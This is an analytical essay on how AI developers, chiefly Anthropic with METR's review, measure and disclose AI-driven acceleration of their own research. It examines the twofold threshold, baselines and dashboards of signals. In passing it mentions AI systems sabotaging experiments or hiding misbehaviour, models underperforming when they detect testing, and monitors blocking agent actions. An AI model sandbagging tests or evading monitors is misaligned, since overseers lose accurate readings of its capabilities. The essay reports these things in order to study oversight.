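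The factor also depends on which tests the index includes and how it weights them. Suppose the 28 points are the average of 36 on coding tests and 20 on everything else, against baselines of 16 and 14. If coding counts for two-thirds rather than half, the factor rises from 1.87 to 2.00. On the other tests alone, it is 1.43. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI maintains, and reported this problem in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the available tests were too easy for the model, and different reasonable selections gave more or less weight to its strengths, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

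The developer must also decide whether unreleased models count. If its best released model has gained 24 points and an internal model accounts for the other 4, excluding the internal model gives an acceleration of 1.60.

A rule could count only the acceleration that AI causes. If analysts credit AI with 80 per cent of the extra speed, a total acceleration of 1.87 counts as 1 + 0.8 × 0.87 ≈ 1.7, and the total would have to reach 2.25 to hit the twofold limit. Anthropic's rule instead counts the full acceleration if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it.

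| What the analyst does | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the last three baseline steps | 28 ÷ 15 | 1.87 |
| Averages all four baseline steps | 28 ÷ 14 | 2.00 |
| Takes the fastest two steps in a row | 28 ÷ 16.5 | 1.70 |
| Gives coding tests two-thirds of the weight | 30.7 ÷ 15.3 | 2.00 |
| Leaves out the unreleased model | 24 ÷ 15 | 1.60 |
| Counts only the part credited to AI | 1 + 0.8 × 0.87 | 1.69 |

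None of these rows contains a false figure. An analyst who uses the two-step baseline and also leaves out the unreleased model gets 24 ÷ 16.5 ≈ 1.45, and could defend both decisions.

Suppose the yearly gain keeps rising by 2 points each quarter and released models stay 4 points behind internal ones. An analyst who averages all four baseline steps would report the crossing today. The analyst who got 1.45 wouldn't report it until released models gain 33 points a year, four and a half quarters from now. So a developer at the line could stay under it for about a year without hiding any results. It couldn't do so indefinitely while it kept accelerating, and the delay would be shorter if the acceleration itself were speeding up.

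### Anthropic's readings, from February to November 2026

Anthropic's reasoning about acceleration had drawn criticism before the dispute over the twofold figure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of the company's February risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and said the overall argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration.

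The Mythos Preview card contained an early sign of that acceleration. Anthropic reported an upward bend in its capability index and attributed it to advances by human researchers. It also acknowledged that the method lags, because a model's score reflects the work that went into building it, so the slope can't show what the model will contribute once researchers use it. Even an honest developer that waits for the slope to reach 2 will therefore learn of a crossing some months late.

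Anthropic wrote in its August public risk report that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" and that its models hadn't reached the threshold. METR later read this report, a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast script from 80,000 Hours.

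If 1.97 is the right figure, then Anthropic's sentence was true by a margin of 0.03. It was also nearly useless to outsiders, who couldn't tell from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.3. The statistical uncertainty in METR's later estimate was far larger than 0.03, and if the uncertainty here was similar, the chance that Anthropic had already passed 2 in August would have been close to one half. A single threshold encourages this sort of sentence because a company only has to say which side of it it is on.

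Later system cards were more specific. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, and about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. A reader who followed only the published figures would have seen "less than 2", then "at least 1.5", then "about 1.7", and might reasonably have thought the twofold limit was still some way off.

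Anthropic then changed its position in filings for its planned sale of shares to the public. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* dates the registration statement to 26 October and the first amendment to 2 November. In that amendment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had not found that any current model had crossed it and was still assessing the data, according to 杨 (2026), *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, in the Chinese outlet DoNews.

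In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold. It cited its general pace and the models it expected to build, not anything it had seen in its current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had written that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

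Anthropic declared the threshold crossed about three months after the estimate of "less than a factor of 2" because the policy counts acceleration that the company "expects". Under a rule that counted only observed acceleration, Anthropic could still have been arguing over figures such as 1.7 or 1.9.

The admission came in a share prospectus because American law lets investors sue over materially false or missing statements in a registration statement, whereas nobody can sue over a vague sentence in a voluntary risk report. The filing is somewhat like the French social security records, a second account that the company gave for another purpose, but it isn't neutral. As 杨 observes, the disclosure let Anthropic stress its technical lead while warning investors that new safety limits might slow the business. The amendment of 10 November also set the price range for the shares, at a valuation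 of up to about $1.02 trillion according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A company in that position has some reason to sound fast and some reason to sound safe, and it is hard to say which was stronger.

### What METR did and found

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to learn whether capabilities were growing faster inside the company, how much of any speed-up AI had caused, and whether some bottleneck would stop the speed-up. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access to their models.

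Anthropic gave METR internal analyses, test scores for unreleased models, historical data on the efficiency of its algorithms, and figures on training compute and headcount. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff members. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. In return for access, Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the published version of the roughly 100-page report. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, which they did.

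The unredacted part is mostly about the index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Interpreted roughly as a probability, that interval implies about a two in five chance that the true rate is more than double the earlier one.

Drawing partly on evidence the public can't see, METR judged the overall rate to be "around twice" that of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or to 3. Those two numbers are informal bounds, though some accounts present them as a second confidence interval, and METR says its team members still disagreed.

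Unreleased models explain most of the gap from the Haiku 5.5 card. Anthropic identified them to METR by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it included the newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The invented example involved the same choice about unreleased models, which here made a difference of about 0.2. thezvi concedes that, on public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and the pace otherwise stayed the same.

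METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods and sets of tests, and with certain models left out. Rodriguez reports that nearly every version still came out at around twice as fast. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, stresses that the estimates varied by more than the confidence interval suggests. Both can be true if most versions came out near 2 and a few came out well away from it. A developer that wanted a low figure would need only one version that came out well below 2.

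#### How much of it AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Its best guess, though quite uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed as of October 2026. It also guessed that other causes had played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez says a hiring spree or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't easily explain why it lasted.

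Some of the public evidence for this is that the bend in the scores came at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Researchers also described trying many more ideas than they could have alone. Staff polls gave a much more dramatic picture, but METR treated them as very weak evidence. The company's researchers were still using AI mainly as an assistant, and METR reported only early signs of AI doing important work entirely by itself.

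The reasoning behind the 80 per cent is mostly redacted, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. The redactions matter much less for the policy than for estimating how soon the acceleration will compound. If only half of the extra speed came from AI, that would surely still be "a substantial part", so the condition about causes would hold.

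#### Reasons to think the figure is too high or too low

uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces, in German, METR's list of ways its estimate could be wrong. The estimate would be too high if METR gave too little weight to non-AI causes, to the index's bias towards tasks that are easy to check, or to reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low. It would be too low if recent increases in some growth rates continued, if automation spread to more research tasks, or if the index understated gains in real-world impact.

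The doubt about 2023 to 2025 is the baseline problem again. If the developer in the invented example had been lagging behind its rivals and would normally have gained 17 points a year instead of 15, its factor would be 28 ÷ 17 ≈ 1.65. On the other hand, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration across several measures around the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it includes much of that faster period. A baseline from before reasoning models would probably be slower, which would make the factor higher.

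METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR compared the present with an average over nineteen months, while Anthropic's test uses the fastest pace over at least three generations, and only from before AI contributed significantly. If Anthropic had one unusually quick stretch in that period, its official factor is below METR's. If AI was already contributing significantly by early 2025, the baseline must end sooner, and the factor could be higher or lower than METR's. Nobody outside the company has the scores needed to calculate it.

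The philosopher Toby Ord made the strongest objection Rodriguez came across. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the line allows for a jump, the remaining slope is only about 1.4 times the old one. In the invented example, treating 7 of the 28 points as a one-off jump would give the same ratio, since 21 ÷ 15 = 1.4.

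Ord's reading of the scores is fair. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, but the only part of the analysis that Anthropic hadn't redacted. METR did say that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. Shlegeris's reply may well be correct, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller against rival companies' models than against its own past. METR suggested that the company might have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

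### Was Anthropic already over the line?

On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic announced this four days later. She was writing for herself, had taken no part in her employer's assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. The index by itself gives 1.9, just short of twofold. But METR's overall judgement was about 2, and the policy covers the pace Anthropic expects as well as the pace it observes.

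Cotra's argument about what a doubling requires also makes a steady reading of 1.9 look less reassuring. When research speeds up, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and each further gain takes more work. The number of human researchers is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that a doubling starts when AI speeds up researchers four- to ninefold, and that this speed-up might have to reach about tenfold after several months to sustain the doubling. If she is right, a developer that reports 1.9 for a year is still automating more of its research every month.

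Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, responded to METR on the day it published. He wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He didn't say whether Anthropic had crossed the line. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. Investors learned whether Anthropic had crossed the line five days later, but didn't receive the analysis.

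McCandlish's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of which research methods work would help competitors. But it doesn't justify every redaction equally. The statement "The private figures give 1.97" would have revealed almost nothing about method, and it would have been much more informative to the public than "less than a factor of 2".

The evidence so far doesn't show that Anthropic gamed its threshold. The company began arranging METR's assessment earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate, and it let METR draw its own conclusions. It also gave METR eleven weeks with the data, which a company trying to conceal a reading wouldn't usually do. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarised one METR review this autumn as questioning the risk report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

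The sequence of readings is also weak evidence of manipulation. A company that speeds up gradually has to pass through 1.7 and 1.9 on its way to 2, whether or not anybody understates the figures. If it were bunching just below the limit, it would reach 1.9 and stay there for a long time while other evidence of its speed kept growing. Anthropic instead declared the threshold crossed while METR's central estimate from the index was still below 2.

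Still, a less forthcoming company could easily have stayed under the limit. Before METR published, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies these risks, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He has since said that he was seriously wrong. If Anthropic had reported 1.3 in August, the best-informed outsiders would not have been surprised, and without METR's access they would have had little basis for challenging the number.

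### How the wording moved

Anthropic first attached a number to its threshold in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its policy. A model met the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely or cause a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", the combined growth of compute and algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one year, measured against the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. It roughly estimated that rate at 35-fold a year, so the threshold was about 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year. In March 2025 it split the two tests into separate levels, each with its own safeguards.

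Both tests have since changed substantially. The replacement test, which once required a model to replace one junior researcher, now requires it to replace the whole research staff at no more than five times the cost. That bar is much higher, and a model could do the work of most of the staff without reaching it.

The speed test is harder to judge. The worked example in the current policy uses a baseline of 9-fold a year, which is an illustration rather than Anthropic's estimate of its own record. Double speed would then be 81-fold a year. The 2024 scale counts 35-fold as one year of progress, so a year at 81-fold amounts to log 81 ÷ log 35 ≈ 1.24 years. A developer with that history would be at the line under the current policy, but only a quarter of the way from normal speed to double speed under the 2024 wording. In this respect the rewording may well have made the line easier to reach,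 which a company determined to avoid the line would not do.

Anthropic gave up a baseline with fixed dates. "Early 2018 to early 2024" is a poor baseline in some ways, because it mixes several eras of AI development, but nobody can dispute when it ended, as they can with the present one. In July, four months before the crossing, Anthropic narrowed the threshold so that steady or slowing progress does not cross it.

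Anthropic can also change the policy again at any time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concluded from the February rewrite that "the central principle is trust", and advised readers to treat the document as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Amodei has defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility. The next revision could be stricter. In its 2 November filing, Anthropic said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible, and that it was considering a policy change to keep humans in control.

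OpenAI's thresholds leave less room for argument over decimals, because neither is close to 2. Its High level, an AI assistant as good as a mid-career research engineer for every researcher, doesn't specify a speed, but Cotra's simplified model allows a rough estimate. If the assistants doubled the company's research labour, algorithms would improve about √2 ≈ 1.41 times as fast. With algorithms contributing half of overall progress, the acceleration factor would be (1 + 1.41) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.2. The Critical level is at 5. A company at 1.9 would then be well above the lower threshold and far below the upper one, so a few tenths would not change its classification. The dispute would instead be about whether the assistants are really that good, which is a vaguer question and perhaps no easier to settle from outside.

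### Does a factor of 2 still stand for the danger?

A concrete red line is appealing because everyone can see where it is. The danger it stands for is research moving faster than people can check it, which is less clearly defined. That danger can be present below the limit or absent above it.

A developer can exceed the twofold limit without adding much danger. One that lags its rivals could double its pace by adopting methods others have already tried, while the frontier moves no faster than usual. Progress could also double on tasks that are easy to grade but barely speed up on messier work, including most of what an AI would need to do to run a laboratory unaided.

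The opposite error is more worrying. Suppose a chip shortage stops a developer's compute from growing, while AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year. The effective scaleup is 1 × 9 = 9, the same as in a baseline year when compute and algorithms each grow 3-fold, so the acceleration factor is 1 and the threshold in July's wording isn't crossed. Yet by Cotra's square-root rule, the researchers are working four times as fast as before, and their colleagues have to supervise four times as much research. When the chips arrive and compute grows 3-fold a year again, the scaleup jumps to 3 × 9 = 27 and the factor to 1.5, even though AI's share of the work hasn't changed. Anthropic's reply, that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, is reasonable as long as whatever is holding progress back persists, but a chip shortage might not last.

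Tests can also become too easy to measure further progress. METR noted that AI's mathematics scores hadn't started rising much faster, even as AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. An index that relies on those scores would understate the change when it mattered most.

These objections are good reasons not to treat 2 as the point where danger begins, but they don't justify doing without a number. METR could test "less than a factor of 2" against private data and show how little room the phrase left. Nobody could have done that with Google DeepMind's term "substantially accelerated". Even if a definite line is in the wrong place, it gives outsiders a claim to check, as long as they can get the records.

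The more serious weakness in Anthropic's case is what happens after the threshold is crossed. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly slow progress over the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident about this, and it warned of a significant risk of still faster acceleration. Safeguards would therefore be needed quickly. When Rodriguez wrote, Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications. Its founders did tell investors in a letter that safe development might require slowing down, especially if AI itself was driving the progress, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

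The duty to show an outside reviewer a nearly unredacted risk report applies to models that Anthropic classes as over the threshold. On 10 November the company was over the threshold because of models it expected to build, but by its own assessment its newest released model was not. Anthropic could therefore acknowledge that it had crossed the threshold and still have no released model to which the duty clearly applied.

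## Could a developer manage a dashboard of signals?

A developer under a twofold limit has to defend one estimate. If it also had to publish how much of its code AI writes, how long its models can work alone and what it spends on chips, a misleading estimate might visibly conflict with the other figures. That is the argument for a *dashboard*, a set of signals published side by side. The weakness is that most of the signals come from the developer's own records and use definitions the developer wrote.

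### What could go on the dashboard

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Five come from experiments, including scores on tests of research skill and how much less compute a given level of performance requires each year. Two are staff surveys. Three track daily work, including how researchers spend their hours and how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. The other four describe the organisation: how many researchers it employs, how it divides its compute, how much of its research spending goes on compute rather than people, and what AI may do without human approval.

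Several of these metrics concern oversight rather than speed, because Chan and colleagues want to know whether people can still check the research as AI takes over more of it. They argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but several together can make up for each other's flaws. For example, if AI took a larger part in major decisions while its work contained more defects, that would worry them more than either change alone. They expect companies to collect most of the data themselves, and acknowledge that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention.

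Companies already publish some signals of this kind. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (added to its shared codebase) in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added an "R&D Automation Index", which grades research tasks from AL0 to AL5 on a scale that Epoch AI devised and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. AI plays no part at AL0 and does large portions of a task under close human direction at AL3. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading" the work, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at AL5 it works with no human involvement.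 By August, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

OpenAI has proposed a different kind of signal, *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it hasn't seen, with lower values being better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of it in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On OpenAI's test text, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37 per cent to more than 45 per cent.

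The best-known signal from outside the companies is METR's *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

The table covers six signals and gives a rough judgement of how hard it would be for a developer to change each reading without changing its research.

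| Signal | Who measures it | Choice that would move it | Cost of moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that AI writes | The developer | Which files count, and who gets credit for AI code that a person edited | Almost nothing |
| R&D Automation Index | Anthropic, with Claude as the rater | Where AL3 ends and AL4 begins, and which tasks enter the sample | Low |
| Staff productivity survey | The developer | The question, the people who answer, and whether to report the mean or the median | Almost nothing |
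| Time horizon | METR | Which model METR tests, and which success rate the developer quotes | High for METR's own figure, low for the choice of what to quote |
| Compute as a share of research spending | The developer's finance staff | Whether share awards count as pay, and which compute counts as research | Moderate, because auditors see the same invoices |
| Perplexity | OpenAI | The test text, and how the model divides it into tokens | Low for the text, high for a change to the model itself |

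### How definitions move the readings

A company can report very different AI shares of its code for the same work, depending on how it counts. Suppose it merges 1 million lines in a month, and AI wrote 820,000 of them, or 82 per cent. The company could reasonably leave out automated tests, which check that other code works. If tests make up 300,000 of the AI's lines and 20,000 of the engineers' lines, the AI's share becomes 520,000 ÷ 680,000 ≈ 76 per cent. If engineers also edited half of the AI's remaining lines before merging them, and the company credits those lines to the engineers, the share drops to 260,000 ÷ 680,000 ≈ 38 per cent.

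Anthropic's index is harder to move because it rests on a large sample. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the AL grade.

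The weak point is the line between AL3 and AL4. More than 90 per cent of the work is at AL3 or above and 26 per cent is at AL4, so about 64 per cent is at AL3, one grade below "leads". If the rater moved a fifth of that to AL4, the headline figure would rise from 26 to about 39 per cent. The difference between "close human direction" and "supervises" is a matter of degree, so a slight change to the rater's instructions could move many tasks in either direction. A new version of Claude might also grade more strictly or generously than the old one without anybody intending it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself raised two of these problems, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

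The index is also hard to interpret because it counts how many tasks have passed a grade boundary. Its rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months doesn't mean that research sped up 26-fold. If many tasks were close to the boundary in February, a modest improvement in Claude would have carried them over it.

The opposite mistake is likely near the top of any scale that counts automated tasks. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could automate almost all of the work and still have little effect on the pace if one remaining human task holds everything up. Suppose a project consists of 100 equally long tasks done in sequence, and automated tasks take no time. Automating 90 of them makes the project ten times as fast, and automating 99 makes it a hundred times as fast. The signal rises by only 9 percentage points while the speed rises tenfold, so a developer could truthfully report that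 its automation had barely changed during the most dangerous year.

The ratio of compute to staff spending is harder to manipulate. Chan and colleagues define it as spending on research compute divided by all research spending, and expect it to rise as AI replaces paid labour. A developer that spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on salaries has a ratio of 75 per cent. If it also counts $1 billion of share awards as pay, the ratio falls to 3 ÷ 5 = 60 per cent. If it then reclassifies $1 billion of compute as product work, the ratio falls to 2 ÷ 4 = 50 per cent. Standard tax definitions of research limit this freedom, and auditors would notice if the company changed its method every year. But the ratio can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as more expensive chips or a bigger training run, and a developer that wants to look slow can always cite one of them.

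OpenAI's perplexity figure depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose a model scores 0.80 per token on a passage of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 800. If a new system splits the same passage into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts the passage as a whole equally well, the total is still 800, but the score per token is 800 ÷ 900 ≈ 0.89. The model then appears to have lost most of the improvement since GPT-4. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A company wouldn't retrain a frontier model just to alter a chart, but it could easily choose whether to report scores per token or per character.

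Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns after pre-training. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they were released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. This makes perplexity a poor basis for an acceleration factor. Measured progress in the baseline years was close to zero, and dividing by it gives an enormous factor that a critic of OpenAI could quote but the company could fairly reject. Toby Ord suspects that the recent drop in the curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of test text is small.

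METR's time horizon is the hardest of the six signals for a developer to falsify, because METR chooses the tasks and does the scoring. But it is too imprecise to settle a dispute over a few tenths. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had come out two months earlier with about 6 hours, so the new model's horizon could be slightly shorter than its predecessor's or eleven times as long. METR could also say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Models may also underperform when they recognise that they are being tested, which would lower any signal that relies on testing.

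One administrative decision can move several of these signals, which is less tedious than gaming each separately. Suppose Claude leads 26 per cent of a developer's research work, and one team that does a tenth of the work has handed 90 per cent of it to AI. If the developer transfers that team to its product division, the index falls to (26 − 9) ÷ 90 ≈ 19 per cent. The team's code may leave the merged total, its compute may leave the research budget, and its members will no longer receive the survey. METR's tests and the company's total spending on chips would stay the same. The useful signals are therefore the ones that the transfer doesn't change, and a dashboard with ten signals from the company's internal records may be little better than one with three.

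### Asking the staff

Staff surveys are on almost every list of signals because they are quick and cheap, but a company can easily change the answers by changing the question.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. The report summarised the results but did not publish the answers, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes. METR concluded in its May review that the survey, with its small sample, coarse questions and flawed framing, provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk". For example, if asked whether a model could replace a junior researcher, someone who thinks it does a tenth of the job and someone who thinks it does nine-tenths would both answer "no". METR's earlier research had also found that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

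Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which in a survey of 20 people would move the result by 5 percentage points. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

The clearest example of the estimation problem is a 2025 METR trial, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes. Sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but AI had increased their time by 19 per cent. They thought they were working 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25 times as fast when they were working 1 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 0.84 times as fast. AI tools have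 improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower". The question sensibly covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. A survey of total output would have counted those fixes as four years of the engineer's work, although no one at the company would have spent four years on them.

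By October, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average in informal Slack polls, according to The Indian Express, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae gives the figure as "up to" 12 times. METR gave the polls little weight because staff had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

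Cotra's square-root rule can roughly convert the staff's answers into acceleration factors. If compute grows at its old pace and supplies half of all progress, a labour speed-up of L gives an acceleration factor of (1 + √L) ÷ 2. The March answer of 4 then implies a factor of 1.5, the later answer of 6 implies about 1.7, and the October answer of 12 implies about 2.2. A twelvefold labour speed-up is therefore roughly what a twofold acceleration would need. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the model is simple and the respondents were the people using the strongest AI. Halving the October answer, a modest correction for overconfidence, would move the implied factor from above the twofold limit to below it.

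The choice of average can do the same. Suppose five researchers estimate their speed-ups at 3, 4, 5, 8 and 40. The median is 5 and the mean is 12, so a company could report an implied factor of 1.6 or 2.2 from the same answers. Anthropic's poll in March used a median. A reader who compares that median with an October mean could see a larger increase than took place.

### Publishing the signals that suit

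A developer that can choose which signals to publish doesn't have to falsify or redefine any of them. Suppose it calculates 14 independent signals, each implying an acceleration factor, and the factors scatter around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The five lowest will typically average about 1.6 and the five highest about 2.4. The developer could publish either set, and every figure would be correct. Adding signals makes this easier because there are more to choose from.

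Outsiders can currently do little about a developer managing its signals. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Chan and colleagues expect developers to publish strong test scores for marketing and recruitment, and warn that they could omit weak ones.

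Confidentiality makes the selection worse. Chan and colleagues rate each metric by how much it would reveal to competitors. Staff surveys and scores on research tests are the least sensitive, while the division of compute between activities is among the most sensitive. Compute would also be one of the harder signals to fake, because developers track it closely to manage costs and plan their data centres. A developer can therefore publish its survey results, withhold its compute records, and give a good business reason for doing so. METR's November report at least includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see the gaps.

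OpenAI's release of its perplexity record doesn't fit this pattern. The record gives competitors a clearer idea of OpenAI's position, but Pachocki wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern. It also shows rapid recent improvement, so OpenAI wasn't choosing a signal that made it look slow.

A developer can also choose the denominator. Anthropic reported that during one week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the compute for its AI research, but about 12 per cent of the compute for AI-driven research. It published both figures and described them as conservative, but a spokesman could quote either one alone. It also reported that its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions that AI agents made in August, or 0.002 per cent. With more than a billion decisions that month, that is over 21,000 blocked actions. The percentage sounds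 more reassuring than the count, and it would fall further if agents took more trivial decisions.

The choice of week also matters, because a single week may be typical or may fall between two large training runs, when safety teams get more of the machines than usual. The banks that shrank in December similarly took advantage of when they were measured, though Anthropic has given no sign of choosing its week to improve the figure.

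### Reasons to look faster

The discussion so far has covered a developer that wants to appear slower than it is. But developers often want to appear faster, because investors pay more for a company whose products are improving quickly, talented researchers want to work at the frontier, and customers buy AI agents in the hope of automating their own work.

METR's time horizon became popular with investors as well as researchers. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another’s time-horizon scores", and repeats the half-serious view that the chart is holding up the global stock market. METR designed the measure to track risk, but a company that sees it as advertising has good reason to give METR its best model with its best tools.

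Whether a developer prefers a flattering signal or a modest one can depend on the audience. Chan and colleagues discuss trials that compare AI working alone, people working alone and the two working together. If mixed teams perform much better than AI alone, the result undermines the marketing of autonomous agents. If AI alone performs best, the result helps sales but may alarm the public about unemployment or a loss of control. The same company might gladly show this second result to a customer but be reluctant to show it to a regulator.

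Signals that are easy to push down are usually easy to push up. If the company in the earlier example counts 1 million lines of data files that its AI generated, the AI's share of merged code rises from 82 per cent to 91 per cent (1.82 million of 2 million lines). Lines of code per engineer are even easier to inflate, because an AI agent can write ten lines where two would do.

Anthropic handled this signal with some care. It wrote that the eightfold rise in code was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and that it didn't reward staff for how many lines they wrote. But the post's opening compares current output with 2021–2025, while the body compares it with 2024. Code per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025, so a baseline that includes 2025 should give a smaller multiple. The inconsistency is probably loose drafting rather than salesmanship,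 but the more impressive-sounding comparison, with the company's whole history, appears near the top.

In a post on the forum LessWrong giving his own view, Thomas Kwa of METR examined what the eightfold figure implies about the speed of research. He noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his model. If engineers spend half their time on things other than code, and every piece of work needs both halves, even instant coding can only double their output. In general, the maximum speedup is one divided by the share of time that AI can't speed up. Useful code could therefore rise eightfold only if that share was an eighth or less. If it was larger, some of the extra code must have been worth less than the old code. One commenter described a team that now tests more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

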